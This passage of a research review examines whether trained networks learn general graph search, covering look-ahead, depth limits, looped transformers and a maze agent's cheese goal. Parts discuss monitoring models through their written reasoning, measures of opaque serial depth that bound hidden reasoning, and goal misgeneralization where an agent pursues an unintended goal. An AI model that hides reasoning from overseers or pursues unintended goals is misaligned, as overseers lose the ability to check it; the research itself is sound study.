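Very small graphs have the opposite problem, because a training set can cover nearly all of their variations. A nine-node star has eight edges, which can be listed in 40,320 orders. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a network that has seen every order could memorize the answer's position in each one, regardless of the nodes' names. Their 200,000 examples would have covered almost all of these orders. The networks did no better than guessing, so they evidently didn't learn this shortcut, but a designer can't count on that. Larger graphs are safer, because the edges of even a five-arm star with 20 edges can be listed in more than 10^18 orders.

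### How far ahead a problem requires looking

Saparov and colleagues describe the difficulty of a problem by its look-ahead, the number of steps a solver must search from the start. Let *P* be the path from the start to the goal, and let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the other paths from the start, which share no later node with *P*. If |*P*| is the number of edges in *P*, the look-ahead is

*L* = min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|)

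The formula takes the smaller of two numbers because a solver can be sure of the first step in two ways. It can follow the correct branch until it reaches the goal, or it can follow all the wrong branches until they end and choose the one that remains.

The eight-cell maze can serve as an example if we close the connection between G and H and point every other connection away from the start at B. The two branches are then A, E, F, G and C, D, H. When the goal is G, the path has four steps, but the wrong branch ends after three, so the look-ahead is 3. The table lists the look-ahead for every goal alongside the results of the earlier rule, which steps to the neighbor nearer the goal.

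| Goal | Steps to the goal | Length of the other branch | Look-ahead | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | Right |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | Right |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | Right half the time |
| H | 3 | 4 | 3 | Right |
| G | 4 | 3 | 3 | Wrong |

The goal H has a look-ahead of 3, but the rule finds the correct first step without looking ahead. Look-ahead measures how far a solver must search if it has no other clue. Other clues may still exist, so a designer has to check for shortcuts separately.

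### Naive, star and balanced graphs

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating training graphs of up to 41 nodes. Their transformer had six layers with one attention head per layer, and it had to predict only the next node on a path to the goal. They trained each version on 883 million examples, generating new ones continuously and removing any that exactly matched a test example.

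Their *naive* graphs are close to ordinary random graphs. The generator puts the nodes in a line and gives each node one to four incoming edges from earlier nodes, most often one. It then picks a start and a goal at random and discards the graph if no path connects them.

The *star* graphs vary in both the number and the length of their arms, so this version included the easier examples that Frydenlund later found helpful. These examples probably explain much of the difference from the 2024 failures.

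To make a *balanced* graph, the generator chooses a look-ahead *L* and builds a path of *L* edges from the start to the goal. It then adds one or more wrong branches of *L* or *L* + 1 edges. These paths alone would leave clues, because the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. Saparov and colleagues add a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with varying numbers of connections. Every look-ahead up to 20 appears equally often. A larger look-ahead would not fit, because two branches of 20 nodes plus the start already make 41 nodes.

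The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs. The last six columns are for balanced graphs with the look-ahead shown.

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | *L* = 4 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 12 | *L* = 14 | *L* = 16 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, *L* up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
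| Balanced, *L* up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs scores very well on naive test graphs but fails when a problem requires looking five steps ahead. Such problems were possible in its training data but rare. The network trained on stars handles balanced graphs well but gets only 65% on naive ones. One possible reason is that the nodes in a star's arms have just one incoming edge, while many nodes in naive graphs have several. That can't be the whole explanation, because balanced graphs also have nodes with several incoming edges.

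Balanced training gave near-perfect results on all three kinds of graph. The model trained on look-aheads only up to 12 still scored 99% at 13 and 96% at 14. Saparov and colleagues say that it did not generalize any further, though its accuracy fell gradually, to 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, before reaching chance at 17. The network had therefore learned a method that worked slightly beyond its training range but not at every distance. Training also became less reliable on larger graphs.

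The result doesn't depend on the numeric format. When the researchers turned the edges into sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step of a proof, training went much the same way.

### Checking a finished task

Before training a network on a search task, a designer can run a simple solver that guesses whenever it has a choice. In a maze, this solver follows corridors, never turns back and picks a direction at random at each fork. If the path passes three forks with two ways onward at each, the solver finds the whole path one time in eight. If the path has no forks, the solver always succeeds, so the maze tests only corridor-following.

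The guessing score also helps in reading results. The network trained on naive graphs seems to improve from 26% at a look-ahead of 5 to 49% at 20. But long branches leave room for fewer alternatives, and at 20 there are only two, so the network is probably just guessing among fewer options. Xu and colleagues deal with this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. For *k* equally likely choices, the usual formula is

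(accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.2 with two arms and about 0.56 with ten.

The designer can also check for local cues by writing rules, or training a small classifier, that use only the immediate surroundings of the start and goal, such as how many edges each neighbor has, where it appears in the input and whether it touches the goal. In a maze, these cues should include distance to the goal ignoring walls. If any rule or classifier beats the guessing solver, the task has a shortcut. Xu and colleagues excluded stars with two-node arms because the correct first node is the one next to the goal.

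The designer should also count how many examples require each number of look-ahead steps. Saparov and colleagues found that most of 10 million naive graphs needed only one or two steps, while anything above six was "astronomically unlikely". An average score on such graphs therefore measures almost nothing about performance on longer searches. Path length is a poor substitute for this count, because a 23-step maze path may be mostly corridor, with a few forks where the wrong branch ends after a single cell. A network could solve such a maze by looking one step ahead at each fork.

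## Measuring how many steps ahead a single pass can search

In principle, a transformer can find a thirty-step path with eight layers, because a layer can double the distance already covered instead of adding one step. Some trained transformers search this efficiently, but others of similar depth fail at four steps.

### Doubling the distance with each layer

Suppose every node has a list of the nodes it can reach within *r* steps. Merging each list with the lists of all the nodes on it extends its reach to 2*r* steps, because a path of 2*r* steps has a midpoint *r* steps from both ends. If the lists start with only immediate neighbors, they cover 2 steps after one round of merging, 4 after two and 8 after three, so a path of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds. In a transformer, the position that stands for a node can complete a round in one layer by attending to the positions of the nodes on its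 list.

The method uses fewer layers by doing a lot of work in parallel. It builds a list for every node, even those far from the route, and each position needs room for a list that could include any node in the graph.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the distance. Clayton Sanford and co-authors proved results of this kind in two 2024 papers, *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* and *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*. The relevant results concern connectivity, or whether any path joins two nodes. According to *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a logarithmic number of layers is enough to decide connectivity. If an unproven conjecture about computation is true, a logarithmic number is also necessary when the network's width (how many numbers it keeps at each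 position) grows more slowly than the graph. A narrow transformer with a fixed number of layers then couldn't decide connectivity in one pass for graphs of every size.

### What a given number of layers can do

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) work out how many layers a transformer needs for depth-first search. Their transformer writes out the whole search, including backtracking, so each forward pass only has to choose the next node. Its input contains the edges, the goal and every node visited so far.

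The size of a layer here means its number of attention heads times its width times the number of bits in each value. This is roughly the amount of information the layer can deliver to one position. It does not measure the number of parameters or the running time.

With a single layer, this size has to grow at least in proportion to *N*² for dense graphs of *N* nodes, because even finding an edge is difficult. If the input contains the edge 5 → 2, the token for 2 contains no information about the 5 before it, so nothing marks it as the token to copy when following the edge from 5.

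Ma and Sojoudi prove the bound by using the network to send a message. Alice has a string of *M* bits and uses each bit to choose where one of *M* edges ends. Bob picks one of these edges, makes it start at node *q*, and uses the network to find where the edge from *q* leads. Alice can send Bob her tokens' share of the attention sums without knowing which edge he will pick. If the network is always right, he can then recover whichever bit he wants. A message that allows this needs about *M* bits, so the layer must be able to carry about *M* bits, and in a dense graph *M* is on the order of *N*².

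A two-layer network needs a size of only *N* log *N*. The first layer copies the preceding token into each token, so the 2 now also stores the 5. The second layer has two heads. One gives a high score to every node the current node has an edge to, but cancels the score for nodes the search has already visited. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbor if there is one and backs up otherwise, which is depth-first search. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, *N*² is a million and *N* log₂ *N* is about 10,000. No network can use much less than *N* bits, because it has to distinguish 2^*N* possible sets of visited nodes.

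This two-layer network doesn't look ahead. A network with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check whether any unvisited neighbor is within a certain distance of the goal. It moves to the first neighbor that is, or follows the ordinary depth-first rule if none are. The first two layers record the edges and list each node's neighbors, each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the distance the lists cover, and the last layer chooses the move. Counting the step to the neighbor, the network looks ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps.

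| Layers (*k*) | Distance covered from each neighbor | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 32 | 33 |

Looking farther does not always give a better move. One example is the eight-cell maze with the connection between G and H closed, when the search is at B and the goal is H. The three-layer network checks whether A or C is within one step of H. Neither is, so it moves to A, which comes first alphabetically, and explores the whole dead end before backing up. The four-layer network finds that C is two steps from H and goes the right way. The five-layer network goes to A, because A is four steps from H by way of B and the rule picks the first neighbor that passes the check. This wouldn't happen if every connection pointed away from B. Ma and Sojoudi caution that the check guarantees neither a shortest path nor a faster search in the worst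 case.

The learning result in the paper's title covers only the two-layer network and depends on strong assumptions. The first layer and much of the second are fixed in the right form, so training only has to find the weights that determine what the second layer attends to. Those weights start small and in a symmetric pattern. The training examples all come from one graph with its nodes renamed in every possible way, and they include the correct next move at each step. Training is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, the network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a 16-node simulation, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

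According to an appendix, this result shows that training can reach the *k*-layer construction, but the theorem doesn't cover any network that looks ahead. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether training finds the doubling method.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

The best evidence that a single pass can search more than one step per layer is the six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs, which was nearly perfect at look-aheads up to 20. At one step per layer, it would cover only six steps, or twelve if it searched from both ends, so it must have learned a faster method. It also beat the nine steps that Ma and Sojoudi's construction covers with six layers, but their formula describes one design and isn't an upper limit. The network may have done better partly because its task is simpler, since it doesn't have to track visited nodes or backtrack.

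But training became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues fixed the network at eight layers with a hidden size of 16 and varied the maximum number of nodes in the graphs. For each maximum, they trained 14 networks with different random starting weights on 236 million examples each. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the training distribution reached 99.5%. As the maximum increased, the chance of success became "vanishingly small", and even the best of the 14 runs had a higher error on test graphs.

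Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network, with four runs for each size. Error typically fell to a plateau, and in successful runs it later dropped again as the network learned to search. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but the researchers saw no relationship between a network's size and how much training it needed to get past the plateau. They found the same difficulty in networks where each position receives information only from earlier ones, as in standard language models.

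A shortage of layers can't explain this. A balanced graph with 31 nodes allows a look-ahead of at most 15, which is well within what eight layers can do in principle.

The six-layer network learned graphs of up to 41 nodes from 883 million examples, so some of the runs that failed at 236 million might have succeeded with more training. Larger graphs also allow longer paths, so it is hard to tell whether the number of nodes or the length of the search caused the failures. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers bigger is unlikely on its own to make them search robustly. They allow that much larger models might behave differently, and that training on easier examples first or running the same layers repeatedly might help.

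### Training on one path length at a time

*The Depth Ceiling* separates path length from graph size. Xu and colleagues ask the model only for the first node of the correct arm in a star graph. They train each model on one arm length and one number of arms (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). They start with arms of three nodes, which they count as three steps, and add one node at a time as long as the model succeeds with at least one number of arms. For each new length, they train again from the original model, so a model can't build on what it learned from shorter arms.

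A model counts as successful if random guessing among the start's neighbors would do as well at most once in 100,000 tries. With ten arms and 100 test questions, guessing gets about 10 right, and a model needs at least 26.

They tested a small eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, and several language models that they trained further on the task.

| Model | Training examples | Steps learned | Steps above chance without further training |
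|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | At least 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | At least 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 8 or 9 |

The last column shows how a model did on longer arms than it had trained on. The paper's summary gives eight steps as the maximum, though one passage implies nine for GPT-4o.

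Outsiders can't train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested a March 2026 version using only prompts, with its written reasoning switched off. It managed five steps without examples and seven with three worked examples in the prompt. These limits are approximate. Without examples, GPT-5.4 got about 25 of 100 questions right on ten-arm stars with six steps, and one more correct answer would have met the threshold and raised its limit to six.

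The test also treats very different levels of performance as the same. GPT-4o was almost perfect at five steps for four of the five arm counts. GPT-5.4's result of seven steps means only that it did detectably better than guessing at that distance. With examples, its average rescaled accuracy (where guessing scores 0) was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six.

More parameters helped much more with the number of arms than with their length. Qwen 2.5-7B perfectly solved ten-arm, three-step stars, which the small transformer couldn't solve, but neither model learned four-step stars with any number of arms. Graph size doesn't explain why longer arms were harder, since GPT-4o learned a ten-arm, three-step star with 31 nodes but failed on a two-arm, six-step star with 13.

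During training, the models usually first learn to name any neighbor of the start node, which raises their accuracy to the level of guessing. A successful model then jumps quite suddenly to near-perfect accuracy. An unsuccessful small transformer instead begins to memorize its training graphs, so its training error keeps falling while its accuracy on new graphs stays at the level of guessing.

Some of the results are irregular. GPT-4o learned five-step stars with two, three, five and ten arms but failed with four. Qwen3-32B learned them only with four and five arms. Nothing obvious makes a four-arm star harder than both a three-arm and a five-arm one, so success probably depends partly on chance, as it did in Saparov and colleagues' repeated runs. The ceilings may mark where success becomes rare, and more attempts at each length might raise some of them.

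### Finding a method and carrying it out

Most surprisingly, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did better than chance on six-, seven- and eight-step stars after training on five-step stars, even though they never got above chance when trained on six-step stars. Xu and colleagues conclude that discovering a method is harder than carrying it out.

Their errors on longer arms suggest that these models trace the arm backward from the goal and sometimes stop too soon. When they were wrong, they often named a later node on the correct arm instead of the first. In the star with the arm 7, 5, 2, 8, this would mean answering 2 instead of 5 when the goal is 8. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

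Attention in the small transformer fits the same explanation. When it solved stars with three or more arms, it attended more to the edges of the correct arm than to the others, starting near the goal in the early layers and moving back toward the start in later ones. When it failed, it spread its attention about evenly. Attention patterns are only correlational evidence, though, and with two arms they looked even whether or not the network succeeded.

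The distinction between discovering a method and carrying it out also helps reconcile these results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose networks searched 15 steps or more. Xu and colleagues point out that those networks trained on a mixture of lengths, which let them start with easy examples and build up one step at a time. Frydenlund's finding that mixed arm lengths make the star learnable supports this explanation.

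Besides the mixture of lengths, the two experiments differ in how often the networks saw new examples. Saparov and colleagues' network kept seeing new ones throughout training, while the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* went through the same 100,000 examples 500 times, which makes memorizing much easier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling, but they doubt that data alone would remove it. A direct test would be to train their transformer on a constant supply of new four-step stars and compare it with one that also saw stars with shorter arms.

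Too many hard examples can also prevent learning, at least in theory. Yang and colleagues describe a result by Ye and co-authors (2026) about a simplified transformer with *L* layers. This model can represent connectivity in graphs where the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3^*L* steps, but it learns to do so only if most of the training graphs are within that limit. This can't explain a failure at four steps, because the limit for eight layers is 3^8, or 6,561, steps.

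The gap between theory and training looks largest for networks with eight layers. Ma and Sojoudi's construction looks ahead 33 steps, while the small transformer learned three. The two architectures are not strictly alike:

- In the construction, every position can attend to every other. In the trained network, each position sees only earlier ones.
- The construction uses attention without the usual softmax normalization in some layers, which lets it simply add up lists of nodes.
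- Its width grows with the graph, and it has extra markers that identify each token's place within an edge. The trained network has one attention head per layer and a fixed width of 128.
- A person chose the construction's weights, and training had to find the other network's.

The first three differences might account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why the trained network stopped at three steps. Even at one step per layer, eight layers should be enough for four steps. Networks with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four, as did wider networks and ones with more heads. When Xu and colleagues taught the eight-layer network to write out its steps and then gradually removed them, it solved two-arm stars of up to six steps in a single pass. It still failed at four steps on stars with three or more arms, so they have shown that the network has enough capacity for the simplest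 stars, but not that it has enough for the others.

Xu and colleagues see the ceiling as encouraging for overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down. But small networks learned to search much farther when their training data mixed problems of many different lengths, as most real training data does. GPT-5.4 is better evidence for their view, because it was presumably trained on such a mixture and still did no better than guessing at eight steps.

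### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, much as a recurrent network does. After training, it can run for more loops than it used in training, which might let it solve harder problems.

Yang and colleagues trained a single attention block, run for three loops, to predict which pairs of nodes are connected in graphs made up of eight separate four-node paths. They then tested it, without changing its weights, on a graph of two separate 16-node paths. With six loops, it classified every pair correctly. With fewer, it missed some connections, and with more, it wrongly predicted connections between the two paths.

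Their mathematics explains why. After *t* loops, the state of the network is

*H*ₜ = *E* + *γ*^((3^*t* − 1)/2) × (*P*^(3^*t*) − *E*)

Here the table *P* describes one step of spreading information along the edges, and in the table *E* every pair of nodes looks equally connected. The power 3^*t* appears because attention multiplies three copies of the current state, so each loop triples the number of spreading steps. More loops therefore help information travel the length of a long path.

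Training learns the number *γ*, which is usually slightly below 1. After three loops, information in the training graphs hasn't finished spreading, and the network can reduce its average error by mixing in a little of *E*. The effect is tiny during training but grows quickly as more loops are added. If *γ* were 0.999, the part of the state that depends on the graph would keep 99% of its strength after three loops, 69% after six, 34% after seven and 4% after eight. Eventually *E* dominates, and all the nodes look connected.

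So for any graph with more than one component, only a limited range of loop counts works, from a minimum set by the graph to a maximum set by training. Training with more loops brings *γ* closer to 1 and widens the range, but can also slow training.

The result is encouraging because the network solved longer paths than it had trained on, with no new parameters. But the block is much simpler than a real transformer: it has no softmax and no separate processing at each position. It also only outputs whether two nodes are connected, and doesn't have to choose a first step from several routes.

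Looping helped less in *DiscoLoop* (2026), which trained a looped transformer to combine two facts stored in its weights, such as "*a* leads to *b*" and "*b* leads to *c*". Two passes through the layers let the network answer some new two-step questions, but accuracy was far from perfect, especially on questions unlike those in training. The paper traces the problem to the form in which the network stored the intermediate answer. Changing that stored state, without further training, nearly eliminated the shortfall in accuracy.

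### Newer and larger models

GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and its result on stars may not hold for later models. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports an informal test of long calculations, not graph search, in which GPT-6 Astra got about three times as far as the other OpenAI models tested when none of them wrote out any reasoning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds that one kind of internal planning improves with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans in this sense if it represents a later word and chooses earlier words to suit it, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next. This is consistent with *The Depth Ceiling*, because looking one word ahead is very different from tracing a chain of six edges, and larger models did better on star graphs too, up to a point.

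Another approach is to calculate a limit from a model's architecture without testing it on any task. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring a model's longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops this measure, which is meant to indicate how much step-by-step thinking a model could do without writing it down. A model may learn to do less than its architecture allows. Xu and colleagues' 32-layer network still learned only three steps, even though it has four times as many layers as their original one.

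## Testing trained networks on new graphs, longer paths and new goals

Breadth-first search finds a shortest path in any graph, because it relies only on which nodes are neighbors. It still works if the nodes are renamed, a thousand more are added or the goal moves, although it may take more or less time. A heuristic relies on some regularity in the problems it was learned from, and it fails when that regularity disappears. Researchers can therefore test a network without looking inside it, by changing the problems in ways that should not stop a general algorithm from working.

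The three main changes are a new map, a new goal and a longer path. Suppose a network has only been trained to go from B to H in the eight-cell maze with the connection between G and H closed. It may have learned only "go right". A new map would reveal this. If we close the connection between C and D and open the one between G and H, the route to H starts to the left. Moving the goal to G in the original maze would also reveal it. A longer path tests how far ahead a network can search, but it may not reveal that a network is just following a simple rule. If ten extra cells separated D from H, a network that searched only three steps ahead would no longer find the goal, while "go right" would still be correct.

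Enlarging a maze usually changes both the map and the path length. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate these two changes for networks trained on four-by-four grids. One test requires a path straight across a five-by-five grid. The path needs four moves in the same direction, which a four-by-four grid has no room for, but it is no longer than the paths in training. Another puts the start and goal seven or eight steps apart, farther than any two cells in the smaller grid.

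### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated the two changes on a larger scale. They trained an eight-layer transformer to write out shortest paths on grid maps with many connections blocked. The input gives only the start and the goal, without the list of connections included in a star-graph problem, so the network has to store the maps in its weights.

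Training had two stages. In the first, the network learned from 10 million random walks across all the maps, including the test maps. By the end of this stage, it always produced valid routes but never a shortest one. On average, the shortest path was about 7% as long as the route it wrote. In the second stage, it learned shortest paths of up to 20 steps on a single map of 2,000 cells. It wrote each path as a series of compass directions, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing runs of cell names.

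The researchers then tested the network on three other maps, with 900 to 2,500 cells and different walls. When paths were no longer than those in training, it found a shortest path more than 90% of the time.

These maps were new only in that the network had never trained on their shortest paths. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which uses the same kind of test, compares the ability to that of a person who has learned to walk shortest paths in New York and can do the same in Paris when given a map. A closer comparison would be a person who had already wandered around Paris for months. Even so, the result is good evidence that the network wasn't recalling memorized routes, because it couldn't find shortest paths on any map before the second stage, which used only one map.

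The network did much worse on longer paths, solving 77% of those with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40. Its accuracy fell similarly on the training map and on the others.

Tong and colleagues considered two explanations. A longer path may be more likely to contain a difficult stretch, or the network may be able to solve each stretch but not the whole. To test these, they cut each long path into two parts, both within the training length, and asked the network to solve each part separately. Out of every 100 paths with 31 to 40 steps, the network solved both parts of about 80, but it solved only 47 of those 80 as whole paths, along with 6 of the other 20. The researchers call this recursive instability, meaning that the network applies its rule less reliably the more times it has to apply it.

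The comparison shows that difficult stretches aren't the main cause, but repetition may not be the cause either. When the researchers ask for the two parts separately, they give the network the midpoint, and choosing a good midpoint is a large part of finding a long path. The network may instead fail because the goal is too far away for it to tell which first step is right.

Two other findings fit this alternative. One is that a probe of the network predicted the remaining distance to the goal, in bands of two steps, with up to 86% accuracy on a map it hadn't trained on. (The probe was a small nonlinear network, because the researchers couldn't find a simpler one that worked well.) The researchers suggest that the network they probed moves to whichever adjacent cell is closer to the goal. This rule resembles the heuristic from the eight-cell maze, but it measures distance along the corridors,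 so it is exact whenever the distance is right. The probe covered only distances of up to 20 steps. If the network has no usable estimate beyond that, it can't use this rule at longer distances.

In a sample of the network's errors on paths of roughly 40 to 50 steps, 45% were valid routes that were longer than necessary, and 49% never reached the goal. Only 6% contained an impossible move, so the network rarely went through walls even when it failed. Giving the network the first 15 steps of a 35-step path and asking it to finish could help decide between the explanations. If it succeeds, the difficulty lay in choosing steps while the goal was far away.

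### Changing the data, the training method and the number of attempts

The network did better on new maps when its training data was more varied. With the same small number of training examples, it succeeded 94% of the time when each example had a different start and goal, but 82% when it saw fewer start-goal pairs with 32 different shortest paths for each. Success also depended on how much of the training map the examples covered. When they involved 4% of the cells, pairing each start with 128 goals instead of one raised success from 8% to 29%. When they involved 32% of the cells, the same change raised it from 47% to 91%.

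The same variety did not solve the problem with longer paths. Adding enough paths of 32 or 34 steps to make up about 1% of the training data raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 steps made little difference even in much larger numbers, and paths of 80 steps made the results worse. The 32- and 34-step paths extended the range of lengths the network could handle, but because they are longer than the 30-step test paths, the result doesn't show that the network can solve paths longer than any in its training data.

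Tong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for producing a correct path instead of showing it one to copy. Training remained stable over many passes through the data, while supervised training began to overfit. However, reinforcement learning never did better than the best supervised network on new maps or longer paths. Sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest raised success rates, but the rates still fell as the paths grew longer.

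*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) is more favorable to reinforcement learning, which it studies in models that read maps as images. Reinforcement learning helped these models on routes of more than ten steps, where supervised training brought only limited improvement. The two results may not conflict, because the paper credits reinforcement learning with encouraging explicit step-by-step reasoning, while the network that Tong and colleagues trained wrote only the path.

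### Recurrent networks on larger mazes

A recurrent network can run for more rounds when a path is longer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues used this to solve larger mazes than earlier networks of the same kind could. Those networks were trained on 9-by-9 mazes and solved mazes only up to 13-by-13, because their answers got worse if they ran for too long, a problem the researchers call overthinking.

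To prevent this, they supplied the maze again in every round, so that the network couldn't lose information about it. They also started some of the training from the half-finished answer the network had produced after a random number of rounds, and trained the network to improve it. This discouraged the network from learning operations that work only in a particular round.

On 59-by-59 mazes, networks with both changes averaged 97%. Networks with only the first averaged 83%, and those without it failed. The best networks also solved 74% of 201-by-201 mazes, and most of their failures there had a single wrong pixel. One example in the paper is an 801-by-801 maze that took 20,000 rounds. (These sizes include the walls, so a 9-by-9 maze is really a five-by-five grid of cells.)

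Bansal and colleagues also changed the goal during a run. They let a network solve a 13-by-13 maze, then moved the goal two steps closer to the start. Networks that received the maze in every round corrected their answers within a few more rounds. These networks also recovered when the researchers replaced their internal state with one from a different maze.

A search process that can switch to a new goal would produce this result, and so would dead-end filling. Once the goal has moved, its old position is an ordinary dead end, and the rule removes the two cells that are no longer needed. Passing the test therefore shows that the network keeps using the goal's position, but not that it compares routes.

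Knutson and colleagues later ran a wider range of tests on the network from Bansal and colleagues and on PI-Net, a second recurrent network that other researchers had trained to reach the same answer from different initial states. The Bansal network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when it ran for 3,000 rounds. PI-Net became less accurate on mazes larger than 59 by 59.

The first network often failed when the start no longer had to be a dead end, although tests of maze size alone might have suggested that it had learned a fully general method. PI-Net had the same problem to a lesser degree, and its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 94%. Both error rates stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew, so a network can cope with larger mazes while still depending on where the path starts. Running the networks for longer did not eliminate this problem or the failures on mazes with loops.

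Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be goal misgeneralization, in which a network remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In a maze without loops, "find the shortest path" and "keep everything that isn't part of a dead end" produce the same picture, so the training data can't distinguish them. Goal misgeneralization fits the failures on mazes with loops, where the first network competently pursues the wrong goal, but not the failures with open starts, where either goal would give the correct path.

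The networks retrained on mazes with loops were more accurate overall, but they extrapolated worse to larger mazes as the number of loops in training increased. One possible reason is that dead-end filling needs very little information about each cell, whereas finding the shorter way around a loop also requires some record of distance, which may be harder to maintain over many rounds.

The tests also cast doubt on a common explanation of why such networks extrapolate. Bansal and colleagues thought their network succeeded because its internal state eventually stops changing. Knutson and colleagues found that it usually ended up alternating between two states, even on mazes it solved. PI-Net, which settled on a single state every time, was less accurate on large mazes.

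### The agent that looked for cheese

In the red-door example from 2019, an agent earns the same reward in training whether it seeks doors or red things. Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent with a similar ambiguity, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes without loops. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

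Alex Turner, who had suggested the term "general-purpose planning", supervised a team that looked for these goals inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues reported the results in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network receives an image of the maze and chooses one move at a time. It has 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position.

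The team first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy: the path distance from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when each of these was small. An efficient planner would have no reason to use the straight-line distance to the cheese. But the evidence that this distance affected the agent's choice is weak, because dropping it lowered the prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

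Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 values each. The team inspected the channels visually and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They then tested these 11 channels by activation patching in 200 mazes. Copying in the values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the agent's preferred move at the fork 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the other maze had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also seem to carry some other information.

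The best-known edit changed one number out of 32,768, setting the value at a chosen position in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent then often walked to the matching place in the maze, even past real cheese.

To measure reliability, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step. Their score is the geometric mean of these probabilities along the path. In 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. The chance of following a path of several steps exactly is lower than its score, because the probabilities multiply. If a ten-step path scored 0.647, the agent would have about a 1.3% chance of taking every correct step. It could still reach the square after a detour, so its chance of arriving would be higher.

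The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's blog post of the same name, likewise describes the single edit as reliable only for targets in the upper right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

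The team also ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The difference from one maze also worked in others, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the agent toward that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

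### Retargeted search or reweighted heuristics

Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations retargetable, meaning that an edit can change where the agent goes. It is less clear that they changed the agent's goal. If channel 55 records where the cheese is, the edit may only make the network respond as though the cheese were somewhere else. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, which supports this reading. The distinction matters for Wentworth's proposal to replace what a system pursues, because giving the system false information about where to find the same thing would not do that.

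The results also seem to reflect at least two competing influences, which the edits strengthen or weaken, rather than a single search process with one replaceable target. The agent is easier to redirect toward places near its usual route, and it is still drawn to the corner when there is no cheese. A single search process should reach an edited target about equally well wherever it is, provided the routes are equally difficult.

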